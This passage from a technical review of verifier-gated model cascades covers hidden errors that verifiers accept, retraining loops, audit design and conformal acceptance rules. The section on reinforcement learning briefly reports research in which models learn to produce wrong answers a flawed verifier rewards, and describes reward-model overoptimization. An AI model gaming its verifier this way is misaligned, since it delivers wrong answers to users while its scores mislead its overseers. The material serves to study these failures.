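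The next table combines both effects for a student that is wrong on 20% of queries. Of the student's errors, 10% pass every check and each of the others has a 22% chance of passing any one check, so a single check accepts 30% of errors. Each verifier independently rejects 5% of right answers, and the teacher gets 10% of escalated queries wrong.

| Checks | Hidden errors, share of all queries | Escalation rate | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Delivered error |
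|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 18.0% | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 24.9% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 29.2% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 32.8% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 36.1% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 50.1% | 4.0% | 7.0% |

Adding a check never increases hidden errors, because it can only add rejections. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) relies on the same property in its method, which accepts a proof only if every run of the checker accepts it. But from the fifth check on, a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong, because the checks reject right answers and find almost no more errors. Delivered error starts to rise earlier, after the third check, because the teacher replaces some of the rejected right answers with wrong ones. The operator also pays for every check on most queries, since an answer must pass them all to avoid escalation.

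According to Han, another check raises the share of accepted answers that are right only if it accepts the surviving right answers more often than the surviving wrong ones. A verifier that is useful on average can fail to meet this condition on later checks. In one of Han's examples, the student is right half the time, β is 30% and f is 33%. The share climbs from 69.0% with one check to 78.7% with five, then drops to 62.3% with twenty, where the independence formula would give nearly 100%.

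One bad verifier can also make the whole group fail. *VerifierBench* reports a test in which 68 to 75 of GPT-6 Astra's 222 checking programs, about a third, rejected every solution to their task. If four such programs failed independently at that rate, at least one would reject every solution on about 80% of tasks.

### What real verifiers' verdicts show

Han tested the model, which gives each answer its own chance of passing, only on simulated data. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) applies the same idea to real verdicts. On the competition problems in MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight language-model judges. If eight equally lenient judges erred independently, each would have to accept about 61% of wrong answers to produce that result.

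Iyengar studied majority voting, which can increase β. If a wrong answer has a 70% chance of passing one check, it has a 78% chance of winning a majority of three, but only a 34% chance of passing all three. On MATH-500, but not on GPQA (a set of science questions), extra votes increased false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances, which lowered the share of accepted answers that were right.

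Iyengar also found that using one average accuracy for all tasks biased forecasts, because the judges' accuracy depends on a task's difficulty. This supports Han's central assumption that some errors pass more easily than others. But no study published by early October 2026 seems to have tested Han's curve on logs from a cascade in which every verifier must accept.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested the rule that one rejection is enough. GPT-5-mini judged 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. It checked each solution once as a whole, then with a procedure that could also check its halves and quarters, for up to seven checks in all. The published scores imply that β fell from 34% to 18%, while f rose from 8% to 15%. Seven independent checks as good as the first would have let through less than 0.1% of the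 errors. The comparison is rough because checking a quarter of a proof isn't the same as checking all of it, but the gap is very large.

The rise in f probably overstates the harm. Of 20 apparent false rejections by GPT-5-mini that the researchers read, 10 pointed to critical errors the graders had missed, 6 concerned minor flaws and only 4 were baseless. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were baseless.

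#### Nine judges worth two votes

The most direct measurement of overlap between leading models comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

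9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors slightly more alike. Errors overlapped almost as much between judges from different families as between judges from the same family.

The figure of two votes applies to majority voting. If a cascade requires every verifier to accept, its reliability depends more on how often all nine fail together. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The average judge was wrong on about 325 pairs, so the other eight shared roughly one in six of its errors. If false acceptances overlapped to the same degree, a cascade with nine verifiers would still pass about a sixth of the errors that one verifier passes.

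Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

#### What separate blind spots would be worth

Rajput and colleagues also ran the simulation described earlier with several verifiers, each with its own randomly chosen blind region. Using four verifiers instead of one cut β from 0.76 to 0.40, but required four verifier calls per query. It also cut delivered error from 25% to 14%, measured after they had retrained the simulated student on the rejections. Fully independent failures would have given a β of 0.76⁴, or 0.33, so the verifiers still shared some mistakes. The simulation shows that separate blind spots help, but the researchers built them in, so it doesn't show that real verifiers have them.

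*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) offers some evidence from real models reviewing code and documents. Two reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the known errors, and replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. Part of the gain may come from the second model being a better reviewer rather than a different one, because the study can't separate the two effects.

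### Trying again instead of calling the teacher

After a rejection, the operator could also keep asking the student for another answer until the verifier accepts one. In the opening example, each attempt has a 76% chance of producing an accepted right answer and a 6% chance of producing an accepted wrong one. If all queries were alike, the final answer would be wrong 6/82 = 7.3% of the time, however many attempts the operator allowed. That is slightly better than the cascade's 7.8%, and the operator wouldn't need a teacher.

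But queries vary in difficulty, and a rejection is often a sign of a hard one. If the student always gets a query wrong and each wrong answer has a 10% chance of passing, a single attempt delivers an error 10% of the time. With up to ten attempts, this rises to 65%. Extra attempts can therefore let more errors through, unlike an extra verifier, which gives the system another chance to catch them.

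Such queries can be common. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark on an average of 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at a problem would include at least one right answer 96% of the time. Calculated from the measured solve rates, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this limit on programming problems. They used short sets of unit tests as the verifier and longer hidden sets to check which of the accepted programs worked. Some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of the programs that passed the short tests were wrong. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten,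 even ignoring the computation used. If the penalty for a wrong program is larger than the benefit of a right one, the best number can be zero.

The programs that passed were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. This can happen even if β rises with the student's ability, as the earlier comparison of a weak and a strong student showed. Iyengar found that β does rise with ability on three programming benchmarks.

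## What happens when the student is trained on the verifier's decisions?

Whenever the verifier rejects an answer, the operator gets a query the student probably got wrong and an answer from the teacher, a better model. Fine-tuning the student on these pairs could reduce its mistakes and the number of calls to the teacher. Rajput and colleagues study two versions of this loop, which differ in how they treat the answers the verifier accepted.

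### Two ways to retrain

In the corrective loop, the operator retrains the student only on the teacher's answers to rejected queries. In the self-training loop, the operator also uses the student's accepted answers as training targets, as if they were all correct. The table shows both loops applied to the opening example of 1,000 queries.

| Student's answer | Queries | Target in the corrective loop | Target in the self-training loop |
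|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 760 | none | the student's right answer |
| Wrong, accepted | 60 | none | the student's wrong answer |
| Wrong, rejected | 140 | the teacher's answer | the teacher's answer |
| Right, rejected | 40 | the teacher's answer | the teacher's answer |

The corrective loop does not correct the 60 accepted errors, because nothing in the operator's records distinguishes them from the 760 right answers. The self-training loop trains the student to repeat them.

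The self-training targets are the answers the cascade delivered, so the share of wrong targets equals the delivered error, 7.8% in this example. The corrective loop also has wrong targets, because the teacher got 18 of its 180 queries wrong. If one model is both teacher and verifier, it will probably accept many of those mistakes once the student has learned them, so the corrective loop can create new hidden errors too.

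### A model with two kinds of error

Rajput and colleagues divide the student's errors into a detectable mass, d = q(1 − β), which the verifier rejects, and a blind mass, b = qβ, which it accepts. One round of training changes them as follows:

new d = (1 − c) × d

new b = b − γ × (fall in d) + g × b

Here c is the share of detectable errors that a round of training corrects. The spillover, γ, is the number of hidden errors that disappear for each detectable error removed. For example, a student that learns to handle percentages from rejected problems may also stop making percentage mistakes that the verifier used to miss. The last term, g × b, is the increase in hidden errors from reusing them as training targets, and g is zero in the corrective loop.

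In the corrective loop, d shrinks towards zero, so its falls over all rounds add up to its starting value, d₀. Hidden errors fall by γ times that total. They started at q₀β₀, so they approach

q₀β₀ − γd₀

This floor doesn't depend on the correction rate c, so faster learning only gets the student there sooner. If γd₀ is larger than q₀β₀, hidden errors disappear completely in the model.

In the opening example, d₀ is 14% of queries and q₀β₀ is 6%. The next table uses invented values: c = 0.5, γ = 0.2 and, in the self-training loop, g = 0.1. The verifier still rejects 5% of correct answers.

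| Round | Detectable errors, both loops | Hidden errors, corrective | Escalation rate, corrective | β, corrective | Hidden errors, self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 30% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 4.6% | 11.4% | 40% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 8.1% | 53% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 67% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 5.0% | 94% | 6.5% |

The corrective loop works in this example, since users get fewer hidden errors and the operator pays for far fewer teacher calls. But hidden errors fall by only 46%, while escalation falls by 72%. By round 6, the verifier accepts nearly all the student's remaining mistakes.

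With self-training, hidden errors fall for two rounds, then rise above their starting level. An operator who checked delivered answers only after round 2 would conclude that self-training was helping. In the model, these errors grow without limit, which is impossible, and Rajput and colleagues note that they would level off in a realistic version.

The model also assumes that the verifier's blind region stays fixed. This is doubtful because stronger students make errors that are harder to catch, so training could turn some detectable errors into ones the verifier misses. The model further assumes that the teacher's errors eventually stop contributing to the delivered error. But if the verifier still rejects 5% of right answers, a teacher that gets 10% of its queries wrong would keep adding about half a percentage point to the delivered error.

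### The loops in a simulation

Rajput and colleagues tested the model in the simulation mentioned earlier, where a fixed random neural network determines which of ten labels is correct for each input. The student starts with 140 labelled examples and sees 600 new queries per round. The verifier is a stronger classifier with a blind region, covering 70% of the inputs, where it accepts every answer. Elsewhere it predicts its own label and accepts the student's only if the two match. At the start it accepts 76% of the student's errors, including some outside the blind region where both predict the same wrong label.

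Each version ran for eight rounds, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds. The student was wrong on 43.8% of queries at the start.

| Version | Student's raw error at the end | Delivered error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.8% | 33.4% |
| Self-training loop | 35.6% | 29.6% |
| Corrective loop | 30.4% | 24.9% |
| Perfect verifier (oracle), trained on wrong answers only | 28.3% | 0% |
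| Perfect verifier (oracle), trained on all queries | 24.8% | 0% |

The zeros come from the verifier, not the training. The student still fails on about a quarter of queries, but an oracle verifier sends all of those errors to a teacher that is never wrong. With the defective verifier, dashboard error ended between 4.5% and 4.8% in all three versions, so an operator couldn't have used it to tell which loop was better.

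Some of these results follow almost directly from the design. The verifier never rejects an answer in its blind region, so the corrective loop never gets a training example from there. Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that it follows almost by arithmetic that the floor is above zero and rises as the blind region grows.

The setup did not determine the size of the effects. The student in the corrective loop ended with a raw error rate only 2.1 points higher than that of a student trained on all its wrong answers, so the blind region did little damage to what the student learned. Most of the 24.9% comes from a blind spot that would exist even without retraining, because the verifier accepts most errors.

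Rajput and colleagues expected that self-training could push delivered error above its starting value, q₀β₀, which was 33.4%. It ended at 29.6%, although about a third of the new training targets in the first round were wrong. They also predicted that the gap between dashboard error and true error could widen under self-training, but it narrowed. The simulation therefore supports only the weaker claim that training the student on accepted answers is worse than leaving them out. Rajput and colleagues suggest that delivered error might still rise above its starting value with real models, because their simulated student generalises unusually easily.

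#### How much correction spilled over?

The student began with detectable errors on 0.438 × (1 − 0.764) = 10.3% of queries. Rajput and colleagues put this into the formula for the floor and solve for the spillover:

γ = (0.334 − 0.249) / 0.103 = 0.83

The estimate of 83 hidden errors removed per 100 detectable ones is too low because it treats every detectable error as eliminated. The final student was wrong on 30.4% of queries and the cascade delivered errors on 24.9%, so the verifier was still catching errors on 5.5%. Detectable errors had therefore fallen by only 4.8 percentage points, while hidden errors fell by 8.5, a spillover of about 1.8 hidden errors removed per detectable one.

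The spillover isn't constant either. When Rajput and colleagues enlarged the blind region until β reached 0.96, delivered error ended at 36%, and their method gives a spillover of about 3. With a small blind region and a β of 0.19, delivered error ended slightly above q₀β₀, so there was no net spillover. They attribute this to the limits of what the simulated student can learn.

An operator therefore can't reuse the 0.83 figure. In the opening example, it would predict that hidden errors disappear, because 0.83 × 14% is about 11.6%, which is more than 6%.

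### Training real students made them worse

The language-model experiments used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Rajput and colleagues applied the corrective loop to Qwen2.5 students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K. They tried gpt-4o-mini, gpt-4o and Qwen2.5-32B as teachers. Training made the students worse with every teacher, and further training raised their raw error to 100%.

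The error floor has therefore not been demonstrated on language models. The formula describes a loop in which detectable errors shrink, but in these runs the student's raw error grew. We can't infer from the flat dashboard during that decline where a successful loop would settle. Rajput and colleagues tested self-training only in the simulation, so its effect on a real cascade is also unknown.

### Was the training recipe to blame?

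Rajput and colleagues attribute the collapse to the training data. The queries the verifier rejects are the hardest ones, and the teacher's solutions are written differently from the student's, so the student trains only on unusual examples and never on the kind it already handles well. Training also failed when the teacher was Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the student's own family, which suggests that unfamiliar style is not the whole explanation.

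The 7B student may also have had little to learn from gpt-4o-mini. The two models have nearly the same published accuracy on GSM8K, and the teacher is likely to make more mistakes on the rejected problems than on average ones.

Neither explanation easily accounts for an error rate of 100%. A student that had forgotten some mathematics should still solve the easiest problems. The broken output format mentioned earlier fits better. If the teachers' solutions state the final answer in a form that the program doesn't recognise, a student that imitates them perfectly could score zero. This is speculation, but it would explain why every teacher produced the same result.

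The rest of the training setup looks cautious. The learning rate was 10⁻⁵, which is low for LoRA. Rajput and colleagues' protocol also says that they restarted from the original model in each round and trained on all the data collected so far, so that damage wouldn't carry over between rounds. This makes the total collapse more surprising, and the training data and scoring are worth checking first.

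Fine-tuning on a teacher's work can fail this badly even when no verifier chooses the examples. In *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025), Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned students on Claude Sonnet 4.5's demonstrations of a fixed set of tasks. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 18% without training or examples to 94% after fine-tuning. On AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate apps such as email and calendars, Llama-3.3-70B's success rate fell from 11% to 0% after fine-tuning, even though the training had appeared to converge normally.

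A control experiment could test whether the student collapsed because of the training recipe or because it was trained only on rejected queries. Researchers would train a second student with the same settings and the same number of teacher answers, but on randomly chosen queries. If that student also collapsed, the verifier's choices couldn't be the main cause. If it improved, training only on rejected queries would probably be the cause, and mixing in ordinary queries might fix the problem. Until someone runs this test, the collapse is a good reason to distrust this recipe but weak evidence that corrective training can't work.

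### Reusing the teacher's answers without training

An operator can also leave the student's weights unchanged and put earlier teacher answers into its prompt. In *From Deferral to Learning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a cascade that does this while it runs. GPT-3.5-turbo is the student and Gemini 2.0 Flash is the teacher. The check is a threshold on the student's confidence, calculated from its token probabilities.

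When a query goes to the teacher, the teacher answers it and also writes a general strategy for similar problems. The system stores both. For each new query, it finds the two most similar stored queries and adds their answers and strategies to the student's prompt.

Wu and colleagues don't report hidden errors separately, but their published rates are enough to calculate them. These are the results for 20,000 queries from MetaMath, a collection of mathematics problems:

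| Share of all queries, except β | Ordinary cascade | With stored strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Student's raw error (q) | 65.1% | 41.8% |
| Student's errors sent to the teacher (d) | 42.9% | 19.6% |
| Hidden errors (qβ) | 22.2% | 22.3% |
| Blind-spot rate (β) | 34% | 53% |
| Escalation rate (e) | 49.3% | 23.7% |
| Delivered error (ε) | 34.8% | 28.4% |

The student improved greatly and the cascade made half as many teacher calls, but hidden errors didn't fall. Delivered error fell because the teacher answered fewer queries and so made fewer mistakes. On a set of questions about NASA's history, hidden errors rose slightly, from 18.0% to 19.1% of queries, while delivered error fell from 28.1% to 27.4%.

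This pattern comes from real language models and matches what the two-population model predicts when there is no spillover. The comparison doesn't properly test the floor, though, because it uses two separate runs instead of following one cascade from round to round. The total may also have stayed steady because the stored strategies fixed many hidden errors while greater confidence let through others that the ordinary cascade would have escalated. With the strategies, 29% of accepted answers were wrong, compared with 44% without them.

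Stored material can also be wrong. In the MetaMath test, the teacher got about 26% of its queries wrong, and the system kept the strategies that came with those wrong answers too. But an operator who discovers a bad entry can delete it, which is much easier than removing its influence from trained weights.

#### Examples chosen in advance

In their main method, Sarukkai and colleagues collect the teacher's examples before the cascade starts. The teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completes 500 tasks for ALFWorld or 147 for AppWorld. At each step of a new task, the student, GPT-4.1-mini, receives the most relevant examples and proposes an action three times. If the proposals agree, the system carries out the action; otherwise the teacher takes that step.

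| | ALFWorld success | AppWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 18% | 28% |
| Student with examples | 87% | 55% |
| Student with examples and teacher fallback | 96% | 66% |
| Teacher alone | 89% | 83% |

The full system cost 41% as much as the teacher on ALFWorld and 29% as much on AppWorld, excluding the cost of the initial examples. The check doesn't affect which examples the student learns from, because they come from tasks picked in advance. The check still has a blind spot, since all three proposals can contain the same mistake.

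Sarukkai and colleagues also looked at 53 AppWorld tasks that the teacher completed but the student with examples failed. A language model judge found an explanation for 48 of these failures, and in 33 of those, the examples didn't show something the student needed. A store like Wu and colleagues' grows only from escalated queries, so it may never receive an example that corrects a kind of mistake the check always accepts.

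### Reinforcement learning with imperfect verifiers

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to each problem, a verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training therefore reinforces wrong answers that pass, as in the self-training loop. The corrective loop never rewards an answer for passing, so this reinforcement can't explain the collapse in the real runs.

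Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors in training on a verifier's decisions and concluded that the type of error matters more than how often errors occur. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics.

Random errors mostly slow learning. In the simplest analysis, they multiply the strength of the training signal by 1 − β − f, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. In one experiment covered by the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

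A cascade's hidden errors aren't random, because they come from the student's own mistakes. In the survey's closest match, an experiment used a model's own wrong answers as the reference answers for training. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. In the opening example's self-training loop, 7.8% of the targets would be wrong, which is near the mild end of this range, but the training methods differ too much for a direct forecast. A mathematical correction for noisy rewards failed in the experiment even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the references helped.

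In another study in the survey, training with judges that were right at most 81% of the time left the model worse than it started, while training with judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. The verifier in the opening example is right on 900 of 1,000 answers, or 90%, which puts it between the two groups. But average accuracy is only a rough guide, because a model in training can shift towards the kinds of wrong answers its verifier accepts.

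The most damaging errors are the ones a model can learn to produce because they earn a reward. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, training on the decisions of a verifier with one such weakness reduced the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Before these studies, researchers working with learned reward models, which predict human preferences, had already described the general problem as overoptimization, in which the predicted score keeps rising after the true quality has started to fall. Rajput and colleagues expect the corrective loop to behave differently, with true error levelling off instead of starting to rise.

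When the student learns errors because the verifier accepts them, the verifier's average rate of accepting wrong answers, β, no longer describes the risk. Aksu proves that a check adds no reliability if its worst-case rate of accepting wrong answers equals its rate of accepting right ones.

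## How can hidden errors be detected and limited?

An audit can reveal errors that the verifier accepts, and Rajput and colleagues recommend running a small one periodically. An operator can also use labelled queries to set acceptance rules that limit hidden errors. However, the methods for doing this limit different quantities, and their assumptions can easily fail in a live cascade.

### Designing an audit

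The operator draws accepted answers at random, and someone determines whether each one is right without relying on the verifier. The operator also checks a random sample of the teacher's answers. The estimate is then

delivered error = (1 − e) × error rate of audited accepted answers + e × error rate of audited teacher answers

If an audit of the opening example's cascade finds 29 errors in 400 accepted answers and 10 in 100 teacher answers, the estimated overall error rate is 0.82 × 7.25% + 0.18 × 10% = 7.7%, with a 95% interval of about 5.4% to 10.1%. The true rate is 7.8%. The first term, 5.9%, estimates the blind-spot mass. To estimate β, the operator must also check a sample of the student's rejected answers. If 78% of those are wrong, the verifier catches errors on 14% of queries, and β is 5.9/(5.9 + 14), or about 30%.

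The number of answers checked determines the precision, and the volume of traffic hardly matters.

| Audit of accepted answers | Observed error rate | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 wrong in 300 | 0% | below about 1% |
| 20 wrong in 400 | 5% | 3.3–7.6% |
| 80 wrong in 1,600 | 5% | 4.0–6.2% |

The first row follows because, if 1% of accepted answers were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. When a sample of n answers contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so an operator who wants to show that fewer than 0.1% of accepted answers are wrong needs an error-free sample of about 3,000.

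Auditing even 400 accepted answers per student would reveal the failure in the earlier example, where a better student improved the dashboard metrics while the error rate among accepted answers rose from 2.6% to 8.5%. The audits would find about 10 errors with the old student and 34 with the new one. The intervals for the two error rates, 1.4–4.5% and 6.1–11.6%, don't overlap.

If a reviewer costs $2 per answer, an audit of 400 answers costs $800. At the illustrative prices used earlier, the cascade with a small verifier saves $11.50 per thousand queries compared with the teacher alone, so one audit uses up the savings from about 70,000 queries. A busy service could afford this every week, but a small one might not be able to.

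### Sampling some answers more than others

Suppose 5% of accepted answers concern drug interactions. A random sample of 400 would include only about 20 of them, too few to measure their error rate. With stratified sampling, the operator could check 200 answers about drug interactions and 200 others. If 60 and 2 of these are wrong, the error rates are 30% and 1%. The overall estimate must weight each group by its share of the accept stream:

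0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.45%

Dividing the 62 errors by the 400 answers would give 15.5%, more than six times too high.

Targeted sampling audits each answer with a known probability, which can vary between answers. To estimate the total number of errors, each error found is counted as 1 divided by its answer's probability of being audited. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) uses a model's stated confidence to set these probabilities, so that people audit more of the answers the model is likely to get wrong. The estimate remains valid even if stated confidence predicts errors poorly, provided that every answer has some chance of being audited.

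Here is an invented example with 10,000 accepted answers and 400 audits:

| Verifier's confidence | Accepted answers | Actual errors | Audits | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Confident | 9,000 | 180 | 200 | 4 | 45 | 180 |

Rajput and colleagues suggest auditing the answers the verifier is least certain about, but haven't tested this. It would probably find more errors per check. But an operator who audited only those answers would miss 180 of the 280 errors, because the verifier was confident in those cases, and would have no evidence that they existed.

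Targeting doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise either. In this example, the standard error is about 92 errors with targeting, compared with 82 for a simple random sample of 400. It is larger because most errors are in the confident group, where finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate by 45.

### Sources of ground truth

Checking answers against a key is easy, but live queries rarely have one. An operator can add questions with known answers to the traffic, though the result applies to those questions, not to the users' own.

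For code, the operator can run tests, but a program that passes them may still fail in situations they don't cover, as happened in the study by Stroebl and colleagues.

Human review suits more tasks but is expensive, and people also miss errors, as the graders did in the study by Huang and colleagues. Reviewers shouldn't see the verifier's verdict, and they should be given some rejected answers too, so that they don't assume every answer has already passed a check.

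Sending accepted queries to the teacher is easier, because the cascade already has access to it. Suppose the teacher answers all 820 accepted queries in the opening example, repeats the student's mistake on 20 of the 60 hidden errors, and gets 25 of the 760 correctly answered queries wrong. The two models then disagree on 40 + 25 = 65 queries, or 7.9% of the accept stream. This is close to the true error rate of 7.3%, but only because the 20 undetected errors roughly offset the 25 false alarms. If the teacher instead repeated 50 of the 60 mistakes, the disagreement rate would be 4.3%.

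A person could settle the disagreements, which would confirm the 25 right answers but miss the errors the models share. To find those, they would also need to check a random sample of the queries on which the models agree. Shared errors are a particular concern when the same model is both teacher and verifier, because the verifier has already accepted every answer in the audit.

### Getting more from a few labels

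A second model can rate every accepted answer for much less than a person would cost. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes the resulting dilemma: a small human sample gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate, while a large set of automatic ratings gives a precise but biased one. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. The formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) can be rearranged as

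estimate = H + λ × (J_rest − J_sample)

H is the error rate people find in the audited sample, J_sample is the share of those same answers that the judge flags as wrong, and J_rest is the share it flags among the unaudited answers. λ sets how much weight the judge gets. If the judge flags a larger share of the unaudited answers than of the sample, the sample probably contains unusually few errors, and the formula raises the estimate. A judge that flags too many answers does so in both groups, so its bias cancels out, and the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance.

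Suppose 8.5% of accepted answers are wrong, and the judge flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, which is 15.1% of all accepted answers. By chance, an audit of 400 of these answers contains only 30 errors (7.5%), and the judge flags 14.5% of the sample. With λ at 0.36, the best value for this judge, the estimated error rate is 7.5% + 0.36 × (15.1% − 14.5%) = 7.7%.

The correction is small because the judge is poor. With very many unaudited answers, combining this judge's verdicts with 400 human labels gives an estimate about as precise as 510 human labels alone would give. A judge that caught 90% of errors and flagged only 1% of right answers would raise that to about 1,900. Giving the first judge full weight (λ = 1) would make the estimate less precise than using the 400 human labels alone.

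The cascade's own stored verdicts can't improve the estimate, because they make J_rest and J_sample both zero and leave only H. The operator needs a different judge, or a graded score from the verifier instead of its yes-or-no verdict.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, shows why the human labels matter. In all of its applications, intervals based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used the method to rank models on three benchmarks with 5% of the items labelled, and reports coverage rates of 89–95%. However, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of this work assumes a sampling plan fixed in advance. An operator who uses earlier findings to decide what to audit next needs one of the newer versions designed for that.

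### What a 5% limit allows

Developers can also use labelled queries to choose an acceptance rule that keeps hidden errors below a limit, but a "5% limit" can mean very different things. Suppose the student is wrong on 200 of 1,000 queries and the verifier accepts 820 answers.

| Quantity limited to 5% | Hidden errors allowed |
|---|---|
| Blind-spot rate (β) | 10 |
| Error rate of the accept stream | 41 |
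| Blind-spot mass (qβ) | 50 |

A limit on blind-spot mass gives users especially weak protection against wrong accepted answers when the cascade accepts few answers. If it accepts only 100 of the 1,000 answers, the 5% limit allows 50 of those 100 to be wrong.

### Setting the rule in advance

Conformal Cascade, the method by Dou and colleagues described earlier, accepts an answer only if exactly one option scores at or below the cut-off. To set the cut-off with 200 labelled questions and α at 10%, the operator calculates the right answer's score on each question and takes the 181st lowest (0.9 × 201, rounded up). If new questions resemble the labelled ones, the right answer will score above the cut-off at most 10% of the time.

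In the full method, the larger model's answer must pass the same kind of test. Each model can contribute hidden errors on up to a fraction α of all queries, so the limit for K models is Kα, or 20% for two models in this example. If several options still remain after the last model's test, the cascade returns an answer, but that answer has no guarantee.

To limit the error rate among accepted answers, Dou and colleagues must also assume that the right answer's chance of surviving on the queries a model accepts is at least the minimum guaranteed across all queries. This assumption can fail. Suppose the small model accepts 20% of queries, and the right answer doesn't survive on 10% of all queries. If the model accepts every query in that 10%, half of its accepted answers are wrong.

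The researchers tested two-model cascades from four model families on 18 multiple-choice benchmarks. Their method was more accurate than the best simpler rule in 49 of the 72 comparisons, equally accurate in 6 and less accurate in 17. They chose the settings for both methods using the test questions, so operators who must choose settings in advance may see a smaller advantage or none. With α at 10%, the right answer was excluded on at most 13.8% of queries in any comparison, within the 20% limit.

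A cascade can also meet the limit by accepting almost none of the small model's answers. With α at 10%, the small model never passed the test on five of the benchmarks, whichever family it came from. Every query then went to the larger model, and the cascade cost 3.7 units per query, compared with 2.7 for the larger model alone.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, divide a total error limit among the models in a cascade. Each model's answer must reach a confidence threshold. The operator sets the thresholds with one set of labelled queries, chooses between candidate settings with a second, and tests the winner on fresh queries. A model that has delivered m wrong accepted answers on n test queries passes if

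(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the model's share of the total limit

The added 1s allow for a possible error on the next query. The cascade goes live only if every model passes. If live queries resemble the test queries, the share of all queries that receive a wrong accepted answer then stays, on average, within the total limit. The limit doesn't cover answers delivered when no model reaches its threshold.

The main experiment used a three-model cascade and a total limit of 45%, which is too loose for most purposes. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the smallest model's share was 26.3%. It delivered 81 wrong accepted answers on 318 queries, and passed because 82/319 is 25.7%. No limit below 30% passed on any of the three benchmarks. The middle model alone was also cheaper and more accurate than the cascade every time:

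| Benchmark | Wrong accepted answers, share of all queries | Cascade's accuracy | Middle model's accuracy | Cascade's extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 16.7% | 83.3% | 85.0% | 17% |
| GSM8K | 23.7% | 75.3% | 86.7% | 6% |
| HellaSwag | 35.0% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 4% |

The MMLU results also contain an unexplained discrepancy. Wrong accepted answers made up about 40% of queries when the researchers checked the models against their limits, but only 16.7% in the final test of the same cascade. That gap is far too large to be chance, and the corresponding figures for the other two benchmarks differ by less than three points. The guarantee depends on the two sets of questions being alike, and the MMLU sets apparently weren't. The final questions were easier in this case, but live queries could just as well be harder.

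### Adjusting the rule as answers arrive

An operator who keeps collecting labels doesn't have to assume that queries stay similar over time. In selective strong verification, a method by Kiyani and colleagues, a cheap verifier scores each answer. The system accepts answers that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to a strong verifier, such as a person or, for code, a program that runs it.

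It also sends a small random share of the cheap verifier's confident decisions to the strong verifier. Without these checks, a cheap verifier that confidently accepted almost everything would leave no evidence of its mistakes.

The upper threshold changes whenever the strong verifier finds a wrong answer. If the limit on β is 15%, the threshold rises by 0.85 steps when the wrong answer scored above it and falls by 0.15 steps when it scored below. These movements balance when 15% of wrong answers score above the threshold. A wrong answer that had a 10% chance of being checked moves the threshold ten times as far, to account for similar answers that the strong verifier did not check.

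This method limits β itself, as judged by the strong verifier, and works for any sequence of queries. But the guarantee includes an allowance for chance, which can be very large. With random checks on 10% of confident decisions and a step size of 0.1, the formula gives, with 95% confidence, a β below 49% after 1,000 wrong answers and below 18% after 100,000. A student that is wrong on 20% of queries would have to answer 500,000 of them to make 100,000 mistakes.

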